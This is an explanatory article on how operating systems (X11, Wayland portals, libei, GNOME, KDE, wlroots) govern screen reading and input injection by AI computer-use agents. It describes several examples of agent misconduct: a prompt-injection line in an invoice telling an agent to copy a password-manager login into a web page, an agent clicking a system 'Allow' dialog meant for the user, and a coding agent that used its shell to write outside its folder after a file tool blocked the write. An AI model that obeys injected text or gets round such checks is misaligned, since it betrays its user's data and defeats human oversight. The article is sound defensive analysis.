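# How operating systems control screen reading and input injection by AI agents

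## How an AI agent uses a screen, and what it means to control that

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical interface. It reads the screen, chooses an action, and sends mouse and keyboard events to the same windows, buttons and text fields a person would use. This lets it operate nearly any program on a desktop without a special connection to each one. It needs screen reading, which is any way a program learns what the display shows, and input injection, which is sending mouse, keyboard or touch events that no physical device produced.

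Screen reading and input injection are both older than AI agents. Screen recorders, remote-support tools, automated software tests and the assistive programs that read the screen aloud for blind people all depend on at least one of them. X11 and Wayland (the two display systems in common use on Linux), macOS and Windows each have rules about which programs may read the screen and inject input. Those rules developed around programs whose developers had decided in advance what the programs would do, whereas an agent decides what to do as it runs, based partly on what it reads.

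### The observe-and-act loop

OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, describes a five-step cycle. The developer's program sends the task to the model, which returns a list of actions. The program inspects the list, carries out the actions in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions. Only the program, which developers call a harness, operates the mouse and keyboard directly. An operating system can therefore grant or refuse permissions to the harness, which is an ordinary process, but not to the model, which may be running on a server somewhere else.

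For example, an employee might ask an agent to copy the total from an invoice in one window into an expense form in another, while a password manager and a private chat are open on the same desktop. The harness takes a screenshot. The model finds the total and the empty amount field in it, then returns instructions to click at the field's coordinates and type the total. The harness performs both actions and takes another screenshot, which the model uses to check that the total is in the right field.

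Agents work with a small set of actions. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent reference page for Claude models, lists 17 tools, and three matter most here. `screenshot` captures the full display. `left_click` clicks at a given pair of pixel coordinates or at the cursor's current position. `type` sends text to whatever has keyboard focus. None of the three has a parameter for naming a window.

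A model can also return several actions at once, such as a click, some typing and a screenshot. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first failure. Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to put that check before each action in the batch, because one batch can complete a multistep task in a single turn.

The screen can change between an agent's screenshot and its next action. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured this gap on ten tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop work, with Claude Opus 4.6 choosing the actions. The gap averaged 6.51 seconds and ranged from 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. A faster model would shorten the gap but not eliminate it, because computing an action always takes some time.

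*TClone* (Huang, Asch and colleagues, 2026) lists terminal output, the internal structure of web pages, and the accessibility tree as kinds of observation alongside pixels. The accessibility tree is the structured description of windows, buttons and text that applications expose to assistive software. An agent that reads the tree follows the same loop, but receives something like "text field, labelled Amount, empty" where a screenshot would show a white box.

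### Three powers that often come together

Reading pixels, reading the accessibility tree and injecting input do different kinds of harm.

A program that can only read pixels can betray confidences. It sees chats, bank balances and one-time codes, though only while they are on display, and where a password manager shows a row of dots it gets a row of dots. The accessibility tree gives a program text it can search straight away, with the name and role of each control attached. It may also include content that the user cannot see at that moment, such as the part of a document below the edge of the window. How much it reveals depends on the application. (Accessibility interfaces commonly let a program press buttons and fill in fields as well, so permission to read can bring permission to act along with it.)

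A program that can inject input but cannot read the screen can still do harm, because keyboard shortcuts have predictable effects. It can delete a selection, send a half-written message or confirm whatever dialog is in front.

A program that can both read the screen and inject input can do most of what a person at the desk can do. It can find where to click, then check whether the click landed there. It can use input to bring hidden content into view, for example by opening a chat and scrolling up. It can carry information between unconnected applications by reading a code in one window and typing it into another. It can also answer questions that the system meant for the user.

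### Why an agent is unlike a recorder or a macro

A screen recorder reads everything on the screen, but nothing it records changes what it does next, so a malicious sentence on a web page just ends up in the video. A macro tool injects input in a sequence fixed by its author, and even a macro that branches when a certain image appears follows branches that somebody wrote. An AI agent uses a model to choose its input based on what it reads, so a malicious sentence on the screen can change what it does.

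In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared AI agents with operating systems mechanism by mechanism and found that whoever controls the text an agent reads can change what it does next. They studied command-line coding agents and excluded computer-use agents, but their explanation applies to both. The user's request and the content of a file reach the same model in one stream of input, and the model cannot reliably separate them. Screenshots are part of that stream too. Anthropic warns developers that instructions on web pages or inside images may override the user's own.

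In prompt injection, someone places text or images in content that an agent reads so that the agent treats them as instructions. OpenAI's examples include instructions inserted into a web page and interface elements made to look like messages from the user or the system. Users deciding whether to grant permission to a recorder or macro tool mostly have to consider whether they trust the program's author, but an agent also exposes them to anyone whose content might appear on the screen.

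### Mediation and the reference monitor

Mediation means a trusted component checks each access against a policy before allowing it. On a desktop, the component that assembles the screen image could check whether a program has permission before giving it a copy.

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) gives the standard account of what makes such a check dependable. It was written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The study describes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every reference a program makes to another program, data or a device against a list of authorized kinds of reference. A matrix can hold the list, with a row for each subject that acts and a column for each object it acts on. Here is the agent's row for the expense task, written as a column beside the access an agent gets when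 it may read and control the whole desktop.

| Object | What the task needs | What whole-desktop access gives |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice window | Read, perhaps scroll | Read and inject |
| Expense form | Read and inject | Read and inject |
| Private chat | Nothing | Read and inject |
| Password manager | Nothing | Read and inject |
| System approval dialog | Nothing | Read and inject, unless the system protects it |

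Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that enforces the list.

- It must always be invoked. If the system suspends the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves. A desktop that checks screenshots but hands the same text to anyone who asks for the accessibility tree fails here.
- It must be tamper-proof, since a program that can alter the check can do as it likes. A program that can click "Allow" in the privacy settings has altered the check.
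- It must be small enough for analysis and testing that is complete, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. A check scattered through an entire desktop environment is hard to examine in this way.

Anderson applied these to GCOS III, a commercial system of the day. Hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the supervisor ran with that check suspended, even while doing a user's work. Treating the supervisor as the monitor did not help, because it was too large, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

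By the same three tests, a rule in the agent's prompt ("do not look at the chat") is not a reference monitor. Li and colleagues point out that the model may not follow the rule, that injected text shares the model's input with the rule and can override it, and that nobody can verify in advance how a neural network will respond. They conclude that the check has to be outside the model, but their experiments show that this is not enough. Gemini CLI, one of three coding agents they tested, has a file tool that blocks writes outside the project folder. This check worked as intended but did not cover the agent's command shell. In all five runs with a real model, the agent used the shell to write a file outside the folder, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write.

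### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines ambient authority as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". Its example is opening a file on Unix, where the program presents no credential and the request succeeds or fails depending on whose account the program runs under. The `type` action is a desktop example, because the keystrokes go to whichever window has the focus and the agent uses its authority over that window without having selected it.

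Huang and colleagues call ambient authority a central problem for computer-use agents, because an agent often inherits access to everything the user can reach, including logged-in browser sessions, access keys and personal files. The machine they studied exposed more than 400 system calls and over 100,000 files, but people and agents doing OSWorld tasks used roughly a quarter of the calls and orders of magnitude fewer files. The comparison didn't include windows, though the table above shows a similar imbalance.

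A confused deputy is a program that acts for more than one party and is manipulated into misusing authority it legitimately holds. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system. The operators had given it permission to write in its own directory, which held its usage statistics and the billing records. A user asked the compiler to save debugging output and supplied the name of the billing file, so the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that the user's authority applied to the debugging output and its own to the statistics. An AI agent on a desktop makes the same mistake if it reads "forward this to accounts" in an invoice and forwards it from the employee's mailbox.

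*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways an agent's case differs from that of Hardy's compiler, which received an explicit file name: the agent's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, the chain of authority runs through several people and services, and the hostile request arrives embedded in content. In the paper's example, a user authorizes an agent to summarize invoices from an inbox. Text in one message asks for a payment, and the agent passes the request, but not the restriction to reading, to a second agent that handles finance. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can identify the caller but cannot detect that a sentence in an email prompted the call.

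An agent can also make harmful mistakes without an attacker. *Visual Confused Deputy* (2026) observes that a screen agent infers its target from pixels, so it can misread the interface and take a privileged action it did not intend.

### Four failures in the expense task

**The agent captures the chat.** This happens even when everything works as intended. The chat is on the display, `screenshot` returns the full display, and the harness sends the image to the model. If the model is hosted, the image leaves the machine. The other person in the chat hasn't agreed to any of this.

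**A notification takes the keyboard focus.** Suppose an agent decides to type the total into an expense form, but a message pops up before the keystrokes arrive and its reply box takes the focus. The amount goes into the chat, and if the agent's next action is to press Return, it sends the message. *ENVS* (Zhou, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) notes that focus changes, notifications and dialogs routinely alter the screen while an agent works. When one recoverable interruption was added to each of 300 OSWorld tasks, the share that a small open model could solve within eight attempts fell from 22.7% to 20.3%. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much larger losses on web and mobile tasks, where ordinary interface noise cut the success rates of seven agent frameworks by between 13.8% and 78.6% relative to clean conditions. The study included 42 kinds of noise, from pop-ups to misleading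 labels, so these losses can't be attributed to focus changes alone. Both papers' figures measure task success, so they don't capture cases where an agent sends a stray message but still completes the form.

Whoever prepared the invoice has added a line telling any AI system that reads it to do something further, perhaps to look up a login in the password manager and enter it on a web page. The employee didn't ask for this, but the agent has the employee's authority. Anthropic trains its models to resist such text and runs classifiers on screenshots, which prompt the model to check whether an instruction came from the user. Anthropic still tells developers to keep sensitive data away from the agent. If the agent complies with the added line, its clicks look the same to the operating system as those that filled in the form.

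**The agent clicks an approval dialog meant for the user.** Partway through the task, a system dialog covers the form and asks whether a program may access the employee's files. Clicking "Allow" dismisses it. OpenAI wants an agent to ask the user immediately before changing the computer's security settings, and to hand over entirely before bypassing a browser's safety warning. For a browser's permission prompt, it considers approval in the original request sufficient. The model and the harness are meant to follow these policies, but the system that drew the dialog treats a click as the user's answer. Anderson's scheme required positive identification of every user at all times, which a desktop cannot provide if it cannot tell an injected click from a physical one. Such a desktop records the agent's "Allow" as the employee's decision, and the monitor then enforces a list of permissions that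 the agent has changed.

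## X11: every program on the display is trusted

On X11, the older of the two Linux display systems, any program that can connect to the display can normally read the screen and inject input. One process, the X server, controls the screen, keyboard and mouse. Application programs are its clients, which send it requests, such as to draw text in a window, and receive events from it, such as key presses. The server keeps every client's windows and images in one place, each with an identifying number, and a client can use the number of another client's window in a request.

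MIT's *RFC 1013* (1987), an early specification, states that the protocol is meant to provide "mechanism, not policy". The window manager, for example, is an ordinary client that moves and resizes other programs' windows, so the protocol had to let clients rearrange windows they don't own.

### Who may connect, and what happens afterwards

X11 restricts connections to the server. The 1987 protocol had a list of machines from which the server would accept connections. Most Linux distributions now require each client to present a secret string, the "cookie", which is stored in a file in the user's home directory. This keeps out other users and other machines, but programs running under the user's account can normally read the file and connect.

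The X server checks little of what a client does once it is connected. *Securing The X Window System With SELinux* (Kilpatrick, Salamon and Vance, 2003) found that any client could read the state of any object in the server, monitor all input and manipulate any window. X.Org, the project that maintains the standard X server, regards this as normal. According to its *Reporting Security Issues*, a connected client's documented actions do not count as vulnerabilities, even when the action is killing another client. In Anderson's matrix, the server decides whether a program gets a row, but nearly every cell in that row permits everything.

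### The requests that do the reading and injecting

*Analysis of the X Protocol for Security Concerns* (Wiggins, 1996) examines the protocol's 120 core requests, assuming that a malicious client has already connected. A client can use `GetImage`, which is useful for screenshots, to copy the contents of another client's window. Even when a client calls it on its own window, some servers also return parts of overlapping windows. `QueryKeymap` reports which keys are down, regardless of which program the user is typing into.

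`SendEvent` lets a client send an event of any type to another client's window. Clipboard transfers and drag-and-drop depend on one type of event sent this way, so Wiggins could not recommend blocking the request outright. According to the core specification, *X Window System Protocol*, the server sets a flag bit on events sent with `SendEvent`, so a receiving program can tell them from the server's own.

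Agents have more use for XTEST, an extension to the core protocol. Drake's *XTEST Extension Protocol* describes it as the minimum needed to test an X server with no user present. Its main request, `XTestFakeInput`, simulates pressing or releasing a key or button, or moving the pointer. The server handles the event as if a physical device had produced it. A key press request contains a key code but, like an agent's `type` action, no target window, so the key press goes to whichever window would receive a physical one.

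Drake left out the recording and replay of user actions as too difficult for a minimal extension. RECORD, which Zimet (1995) designed and described in *Record Extension Protocol Specification*, added recording. It intercepts traffic inside the server, so a recording client can receive every device event, including those the server delivers to no program. Zimet had automated playback in mind. A tool would record a button press and its consequence, such as a new window opening. During playback, it would send the press through XTEST and wait for the same window before continuing. This resembles an agent's observe-and-act loop, except that the sequence is fixed in advance.

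In the expense task, then, the harness needs only a connection to the display. It can capture the invoice and the form, and with the same request the private chat and whatever the password manager is showing. If an approval dialog is an ordinary X11 window, the harness can click "Allow" in it. The user has granted none of this separately and has no switch for taking part of it back. Every other program on the display has the same access, so a dishonest invoice viewer could read the chat without involving the agent at all. (The accessibility tree travels over a separate channel, which the X server does not control.)

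### Trusted and untrusted clients

Wiggins's analysis led to the SECURITY extension, which divides clients into trusted and untrusted. Trusted clients keep all the powers above. Untrusted clients may interfere with one another but, in most respects, not with trusted clients. *Security Extension Specification* (Wiggins, 1996) sets out how the server should respond when an untrusted client tries to interfere with a trusted one.

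| What the untrusted client attempts | What the server does |
|---|---|
| Copy the image of a trusted client's window | Returns an error, as if the window did not exist |
| Copy its own window where another covers it | Fills the covered part with a pattern |
| Ask which keys are down while the user types into a trusted window | Reports that none are |
| Take the keyboard focus at that moment | Nothing |
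| Fetch clipboard contents owned by a trusted client | Returns no contents |
| Look for an extension classed as insecure | Reports that it is not there |

An extension counts as secure only if there is no significant known way for an untrusted client to use it to steal, change or destroy trusted clients' data. XTEST and RECORD fail that test. An untrusted agent would therefore lose XTEST and its view of the trusted windows, while a trusted agent would keep full access. If the invoice viewer and the expense form also ran as untrusted clients, the agent could read both but not the chat or the password manager. It still could not use XTEST.

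Few people used the extension. To start an untrusted client, a program has to request a special authorization from the server, which is cumbersome, although the remote-login program `ssh` does so. Existing applications were a bigger obstacle. *RFC* (Weigelt, 2025), a post to the X.Org developers' mailing list, reported that several crash when run as untrusted because they do not handle refusals from the server. The news site OSnews wrote in August 2025 that almost nobody had adopted the extension and that modernizing it would take an "astronomical" amount of work. One of the site's readers called this an exaggeration and blamed lack of interest.

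In *Securing X*, X developer Keith Packard considers two other ways to tighten the server. The first, turning off the testing extensions by default, would stop most input injection but also break accessibility. The second would make most clients untrusted and reserve the testing extensions, screen capture and similar powers for a few privileged clients, which would let assistive software work again. An agent would presumably have to be one of those privileged clients.

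### Finer checks inside the server

With only two groups, a policy cannot let a program read one window but not another. Kilpatrick and colleagues designed a scheme that could. It extended the labels and policy of SELinux, a Linux access-control system, to objects inside the X server. The X Access Control Extension (XACE) later provided a general framework for such schemes.

XACE consists of hooks, points in the server's code where it checks a request before carrying it out. For example, when a client calls `GetImage`, a hook passes the client, the window and the kind of access, here "read", to a separate security module. The module decides whether to allow the request, and XACE enforces the decision. A similar hook treats `XTestFakeInput` as a write to an input device. In principle, this is Anderson's matrix, with a check for each client and object.

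*XACE Spec* acknowledges that, for some protocol extensions, the only restriction available was to deny access completely. XACE's hooks also do nothing until somebody supplies a module and a policy. When Walsh (2007), in *XACE-SELINUX branch ready for merge*, announced new versions of the SELinux module and the SECURITY extension, both were off by default. An administrator who turned on the SELinux module would still have needed a policy that left the desktop usable. Kilpatrick and colleagues had already explained that this is hard because cut-and-paste depends on clients being allowed to modify one another's objects, and a window manager needs enough power to subvert nearly any policy. They also considered the server's code too large to evaluate easily, a problem under Anderson's third requirement.

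### A separate server for each group

Programs cannot spy on one another through an X server they do not share. A nested server such as Xnest allows this separation on one screen by acting as a client of the real server and as a complete server for the programs inside it. Nested servers do not sandbox those programs. Gentoo Wiki's *File:X11 xephyr abstract unix domain sockets.png* shows that programs inside Xephyr, another nested server, can still reach the parent desktop's communication channels unless something else restricts their network access. Kilpatrick and colleagues thought separate servers would give more assurance than checks inside one, but would be awkward to use and unsuited to a system with many security domains.

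Military users had a stronger reason to put up with the awkwardness, because they wanted to show secret and unclassified windows on one screen without information leaking between them. The US requirements for such workstations included a visible classification label on each window, which applications could not fake, and a trusted path for input, a channel that other programs can neither imitate nor intercept. Epstein, McHugh and colleagues (1993) built a prototype, TX, to meet the architectural requirements of class B3, the second-highest in the Defense Department's rating scheme. Class B3 required a reference monitor of the kind Anderson described.

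Some of this research became products. The X extension in Trusted Solaris isolated the clients at each classification level. Coopersmith (2025) recalls in *RFC* that it also returned fake success messages so that fewer applications would break. Its source code has since been removed. Kilpatrick and colleagues observed that many of the solutions fitted the government's classification model and never came into widespread use. That model would not separate an expense form from a private chat if both were unclassified, as they may well be.

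### XLibre's namespaces

In June 2025 Weigelt released XLibre, a fork of the X.Org server. *Xlibre 25.0 summer solstice release* (Weigelt, 2025) lists Xnamespace among the changes, an extension that puts clients into isolated groups. According to its documentation, *Xnamespace extension v1.0*, clients in different namespaces cannot send each other messages or access each other's resources, and each namespace has its own clipboard. The token a client presents when connecting determines its namespace. Weigelt planned for the server to imitate forbidden operations where possible, because an outright refusal could crash applications.

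This improves on the SECURITY extension because it allows more than two groups. The agent, the invoice and the expense form could share one namespace while the chat and the password manager ran in another. But someone has to write the configuration file before the server starts, and without one the extension is off. Programs in the same namespace aren't protected from each other, and the root namespace has no restrictions. The separation also depends on keeping each namespace's token away from programs that belong in other namespaces.

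XLibre's 25.1 series, which includes Xnamespace, became stable in June 2026, according to Linuxiac's *XLibre Marks Its First Anniversary With Stable 25.1 Xserver Release*. Phoenix, a new X server that does not reuse X.Org's code, is also meant to isolate applications, according to OSnews' *Phoenix a modern X server written in Zig*. In *Wayland starting to work*, pizza (2026), a commenter on the Linux news site LWN, doubted that such projects could add much, because anything really new needs support from applications and toolkits, and people stay with X11 so that nothing breaks. This objection is weaker against Xnamespace if the imitation works. X11 still trusts every program on the display by default, as it did in 1987.

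### What Xwayland keeps and what it cuts off

Most people on a current Linux desktop use X11 through Xwayland, an X server that runs as a Wayland client and lets old applications work unmodified. On Wayland, the compositor combines all windows into the displayed image and routes input.

X11 programs in a session usually share one Xwayland server, where they can still read one another's windows and send one another input. If the chat and the harness are both X11 programs, the harness can therefore read the chat. Native Wayland windows do not exist inside Xwayland, so `GetImage` cannot copy them. Keystrokes meant for those windows don't pass through Xwayland either, and XTEST events don't reach them unless the compositor forwards them. An agent that relies on X11 requests therefore sees and controls only part of the desktop, and which part depends on how each application was built.

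The separation is incomplete because the compositor still has to manage X11 windows. Leonard (2021), who had hoped that Xwayland would handle everything specific to X11, found that some X11 code has to remain in the compositor, which everything else depends on.

### X11 in late 2026, and why agents still use it

Linux desktops are moving away from X11 as their main display system. By December 2025, most major distributions and desktop environments had dropped it or were dropping it, according to Linuxiac's *Phoenix Emerges as a Modern X Server Written From Scratch in Zig*. According to a 2026 reply in the Ubuntu forum thread *Recent X11 Change*, Wayland has already replaced X11 in Ubuntu's development. KDE has been moving towards a Plasma desktop without X11, and Xfce's developers have published a roadmap for their own Wayland compositor. X.Org still maintains the code, and its *Security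 Advisories* list October 2025 fixes for three flaws in both the X server and Xwayland.

Developers of computer-use agents still use X11 for virtual displays in containers. Anthropic's reference setup, for instance, uses Xvfb, an X server that draws into memory instead of onto a monitor. Xvfb needs no graphics hardware or special privileges, so it runs easily on a rented server. Nobody has to answer a permission dialog. XTEST, which Drake wrote for unattended testing, also suits a machine with no keyboard.

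X11's lack of control between programs also matters less in a container that holds only what the task needs. If only the invoice and the expense form are open on the virtual display, the agent has no chat to capture. But the container does not separate programs that share the display inside it, so if a developer also opens the employee's mailbox there, the agent can read and control it.

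## Wayland: the compositor decides and portals ask the user

On Wayland, a program can use only its own windows. It does not receive their positions on the screen or any IDs for other programs' windows, so it could not specify another program's window in a request like X11's `GetImage`. Input goes only from the compositor to programs, and the core protocol has no request for injecting it.

A compositor can add such powers through protocol extensions. Stone (2021) notes in *Proxying Wayland for security* that a program can copy screen contents only if the compositor has added an extension for it, and that compositors differ on this.

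The isolation broke everyday software. The maintainer of xdotool, an X11 automation tool, recalls in *Exploring the Fragmentation of Wayland, an xdotool adventure* that Ubuntu made Wayland its default in 2017 but returned to X11 in the next release because screen sharing and remote desktop weren't available. Developers had to restore both through separate interfaces. The most widely shared are portals, desktop services that programs use to request access to a resource. The user decides whether to grant each request, unless a stored permission already covers it.

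### One process between programs and the desktop

Portals began as a way for sandboxed applications to reach the rest of the system. Flatpak, which packages Linux applications, restricts that access when it runs them, so an application may need help even to open a file. Peter Hutterer, a Red Hat engineer who works on Linux input, explains in *Flatpak portals* (2021) that there is only one portal process, `xdg-desktop-portal`. Programs reach it over D-Bus, the usual Linux system for messages between programs. It forwards each request to the desktop's backend, which shows the dialogs and deals with the compositor.

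In *RFC: libei*, a message to Wayland's developers, Ådahl (2020) compares the portal process to a firewall. The process identifies the sandboxed application that is calling, checks that the request is valid and looks up any decision the user has already made. It contacts the backend, which the application cannot reach directly, only after these steps. The portal thus acts as a broker, obtaining access that the application lacks and passing on a limited part of it.

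A broker must also resist attacks from the programs it serves. Debian lists three security issues from 2026 in *xdg-desktop-portal*, one of which let a malicious sandboxed application divert copied or dragged data meant for another program. None involved screen capture or input injection. Version 1.22.1 fixes all three, but they were still open in Debian's stable release in late October 2026.

### A session, call by call

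The ScreenCast portal lets an agent's harness capture the screen, and the RemoteDesktop portal lets it inject input. A harness normally needs both and can combine them in one session. Flatpak's *ScreenCast* and *Remote Desktop* document the calls.

| Call | What the program requests | What the user can choose |
|---|---|---|
| `CreateSession` | An empty session | Nothing |
| `SelectDevices` | Keyboard, pointer, touchscreen or a combination, and how long the permission should last | Nothing yet |
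| `SelectSources` | Monitors, windows or a new virtual monitor, and whether the user may pick several | Nothing yet |
| `Start` | The start of the session | What to share and which devices to allow, typically in a dialog |
| `OpenPipeWireRemote` | The connection that carries the picture | Nothing further |
| `ConnectToEIS` | The connection that carries the input | Nothing further |

The user therefore makes every choice at `Start`, but only among the options the program has already set. By default, the program requests broad access, covering every type of device and a monitor rather than a window. To let the user share only an invoice and a form, the harness has to request windows and allow the user to select more than one. After the dialog, the portal reports which devices the user allowed and whether the clipboard is included, and returns one or more video streams.

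PipeWire, the Linux service for passing audio and video between programs, carries those streams. Each stream is labelled with its size and whether it shows a monitor, a window or a virtual monitor. It may also have an identifier that links it to a region where the program can click. Ådahl explains that the portal gives the PipeWire connection access to only the chosen streams before handing it over, so a program that received one window cannot use that connection to see the others.

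The portal's device types are keyboard, pointer and touchscreen, and its keyboard calls have no parameter for a window. A program with keyboard access can therefore type into whichever window has the focus, even if the user shared only one window, unless the compositor prevents it.

### What a restore token does

A program can ask for its permission to last for one session, for as long as the program is running, or until the user revokes it. If the desktop grants either of the longer periods, `Start` returns a restore token. The program passes the token to `SelectDevices` next time, and the desktop can set up the same session without a dialog. In a combined session, according to KDE's *RemoteDesktop*, only the token passed with the device request has any effect.

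The token works once, and each new session supplies a replacement. If the user has withdrawn permission, or a monitor or window from the earlier session no longer exists, the desktop ignores the token and asks the user again. It may also offer the user a shorter period of permission than the program requested.

These rules depend on both sides following them. In the 2024 KDE report *Persistence in the remote desktop portal does not work across reboots*, a user observed that GNOME and KDE both seemed to return the same token each time. *Remote desktop restore token is given when restore is unchecked* (Szczygieł, 2026) describes a more serious fault in KDE, where a program still received a working token after the user cleared the checkbox that allowed later sessions. KDE fixed this in May 2026.

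Programs also fail to use the tokens they get. A customer of the remote-support product ScreenConnect traced its Linux client's calls and reported the result in *Linux client repeatedly opens GNOME Remote Desktop permission dialogs and ignores restore_token*. The client asked for keyboard and pointer access that would last until revoked, then closed the session and opened another. GNOME showed the permission dialog about eight times before the viewer became usable.

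### libei and the emulated input server

`ConnectToEIS` connects the program to an emulated input server (EIS), which is normally part of the compositor. The program uses libei, a library for emulated input that Hutterer proposed in 2020. The events it sends need no further interpretation. A program using libei sends the compositor a click, for example, whereas the system has to work out whether a user touching a touchpad meant to click.

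The compositor keeps control after the connection opens. Hutterer writes in *libei integrations in the XDG RemoteDesktop and InputCapture portals* that the compositor decides which virtual devices the program has and when each may send events. For instance, it could offer a pointer but no keyboard, leaving the program unable to type. It can also pause a device it has already offered.

Hutterer's original proposal, which Ådahl quotes, gave two hypothetical examples of how a compositor might use this. The compositor could suspend emulated input while a password prompt is open, or accept input from a software security key only during such a prompt. Suspending input would also stop an agent from clicking "Allow" in a system dialog. The compositor can treat emulated events differently because it receives them on a separate channel. libei's *EI Protocol documentation* states that other programs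 receive emulated events in the same form as events from real devices, so they can't tell the two apart.

Before libei, programs sent each key press and pointer movement through the portal over D-Bus, and every event woke at least four processes. Those older calls still exist, but they return errors once a session has an EIS connection, which is faster and bypasses the portal. Hutterer (2020), in a follow-up to *RFC: libei*, wrote that the portal had no further control once it had handed over the connection, though he expected that to change. Ådahl recommended that compositors watch the stored permissions themselves, so they could end a running session when the user withdrew consent. In Anderson's terms, the portal checks the opening of the session, and the compositor has to check everything the program does in it.

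Portals have supported libei since 2023, and Xwayland can now send XTEST events through the same route after asking for permission. libei 1.6, released in May 2026, added a way to send text. Earlier versions sent key codes, which identify physical keys. The keyboard layout determines which characters those keys produce, so a program had to find the right key for each character. An agent's `type` action starts from a string, so it should fit the new interface better. Compositors can choose whether to provide it, as Hutterer notes in *libei and keysym/text events*.

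### How the portal learns who is asking

A permission dialog is of little use if it cannot name the program requesting access. For a sandboxed application, the portal gets the name from the sandbox. Flatpak puts an identifying file inside each sandbox, and other sandboxes use security labels. The application does not supply the name itself because, as Ådahl puts it, applications "per definition cannot be trusted". The portal passes the name to the desktop's backend with the request, and Flatpak's documentation for backends lists it as a parameter of `Start`.

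For other programs, the portal relies on weaker evidence. GNOME's *Using Portals with unsandboxed apps* explains that the portal looks at the name of the systemd unit, the group in which the system's service manager placed the program. This works if whatever launched the program followed a naming standard. Programs started from a terminal or on demand by D-Bus don't meet that standard, so the portal has an empty name for them. Some portals then use the phrase "requesting app" in their dialogs. A harness that a developer starts as a script from a terminal is likely to have an empty name too.

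An unsandboxed program can register a name for itself if it does so before making any other portal call. Flatpak's *API Reference* says this feature is expected to be retired eventually. Registration helps an honest program whose launcher didn't follow the standard, but it doesn't prove identity, because the program chooses what to register. Ådahl noted in 2020 that to remember a user's decision about an unsandboxed program, the portal would have to "blindly trust" an identifier that the program supplied.

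An unsandboxed program may be able to bypass the portal, as GNOME's article mentions in passing. How much it can do without the portal depends on the compositor.

### GNOME, KDE and the wlroots family

GNOME's compositor is Mutter and KDE's is KWin. Many smaller compositors, including Sway, build on the wlroots library. Hyprland is an independent compositor with its own portal backend. ArchWiki's *XDG Desktop Portal* lists which backends support which portals, and Wayland's *Security context* lists which compositors accept a label identifying a sandboxed program.

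| | GNOME | KDE | Sway | Hyprland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenCast portal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| RemoteDesktop portal | Yes | Yes | Not in the usual backend | Not in its own backend |
| Capture by other routes | Generally closed to ordinary programs | Open to programs that declare it | Open through extensions | Open unless the user turns on permissions |
| Labels for sandboxed programs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

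GNOME has the fewest ways around the portals. Stone observed that Mutter tends not to implement extensions for copying the screen, so its lack of sandbox labels matters less. Mutter has its own D-Bus interfaces for casting and control, but GNOME's *Remote desktop and screen casting in Wayland* directs applications to the portals. The main exception is GNOME Shell extensions, add-ons that run inside the compositor, which is the component that is supposed to do the checking. Cua, which makes a driver for computer-use agents, explains in *Linux and Wayland* that it installs such an extension to find out where windows are, because an ordinary program cannot.

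KDE supports both portals but also keeps several private interfaces. For the one that captures the screen, LizardByte's *kwin::screencast_permission_helper_t Class Reference*, part of the documentation for the game-streaming program Sunshine, explains that KWin grants access to programs whose installed description file declares a need for it. KWin checks the file but doesn't ask the user. Another interface injects input, and its description, *org_kde_kwin_fake_input*, warns that regular programs must not use it and that a compositor should not trust what arrives through it. KDE's RemoteDesktop portal used to let in unsandboxed programs without the user's permission, but KDE removed that exception when it added restore tokens.

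The portal dialog offers much less protection on wlroots compositors. These compositors tend to provide screen capture through a Wayland extension that unsandboxed programs can use directly, and some provide virtual keyboards and pointers in the same way. The usual portal backend supports screen casting but not remote control, and the libei project's *Tracking issue for portal support* lists wlroots as "not planned". Even a request made through the portal may not reach the user. The backend needs a separate program to show a menu of monitors, and if no such program is installed, it shares the first monitor without asking.

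The compositor can close these routes itself. Wayland's server library has a filter that controls which extensions each program can see, and Stone recommended using it to reserve capture for trusted programs. Weston, the project's reference compositor, already does this for its own screenshot tool. The filter can use sandbox labels to identify applications. The sandbox opens a separate connection to the compositor and attaches the application's name to it, and the compositor can then hide capture and input extensions from anything using that connection. Programs outside a sandbox don't have this label.

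Mir and Hyprland instead let the person running the desktop decide whether to allow screen capture. In Mir, Canonical's compositor toolkit, whoever starts the compositor must enable the capture extensions, according to Canonical's *How to enable screencasting*. Sharing a single window is still unreliable, according to the same guide, because resizing the window can end the cast. Hyprland added permission prompts for direct capture in version 0.49, released in 2025, but left them off by default. Linuxiac's *Hyprland 0.49 Introduces Fine-Grained Permissions* says that most other compositors still let any application record the screen through direct calls, which is too broad if it is meant to include GNOME.

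Hyprland has a similar permission for connecting keyboards, including virtual ones, but allows them by default. It also requires the portal to have permission to capture the screen, like any other application. Its documentation suggests a rule that always allows the portal to capture, so that the portal's own dialog is the check on programs that use it.

In the expense task, the agent's access depends on the desktop and on how the harness requests it. On GNOME, the employee can share only the invoice and the form, which keeps the private chat and the password manager out of the agent's screenshots. But if a chat message takes the keyboard focus, the agent can still type the total into the reply box. If the employee ticks the option to remember the choice, next month's session may start without a dialog, with the same devices and whatever windows the desktop can restore. On Sway, an unsandboxed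 harness can capture the whole display, including the chat, and the employee may see no dialog.

### When nobody is there to consent

A portal session assumes that somebody is at the computer when it starts. This suits a worker who wants help from the IT department, but not someone connecting to an office computer from home. Developers of Google's Chrome Remote Desktop raised this problem with GNOME in 2022, in *Chrome Remote Desktop Support for GNOME/Wayland*. In a later discussion with wlroots developers, *(Discussion) Supporting the persistent graphical remote access use case*, the team said such a product has to accept a connection as soon as the machine boots, without approval for each session. It also has to arrange virtual monitors to match the remote user's screen, and hide the session from anyone standing at the machine.

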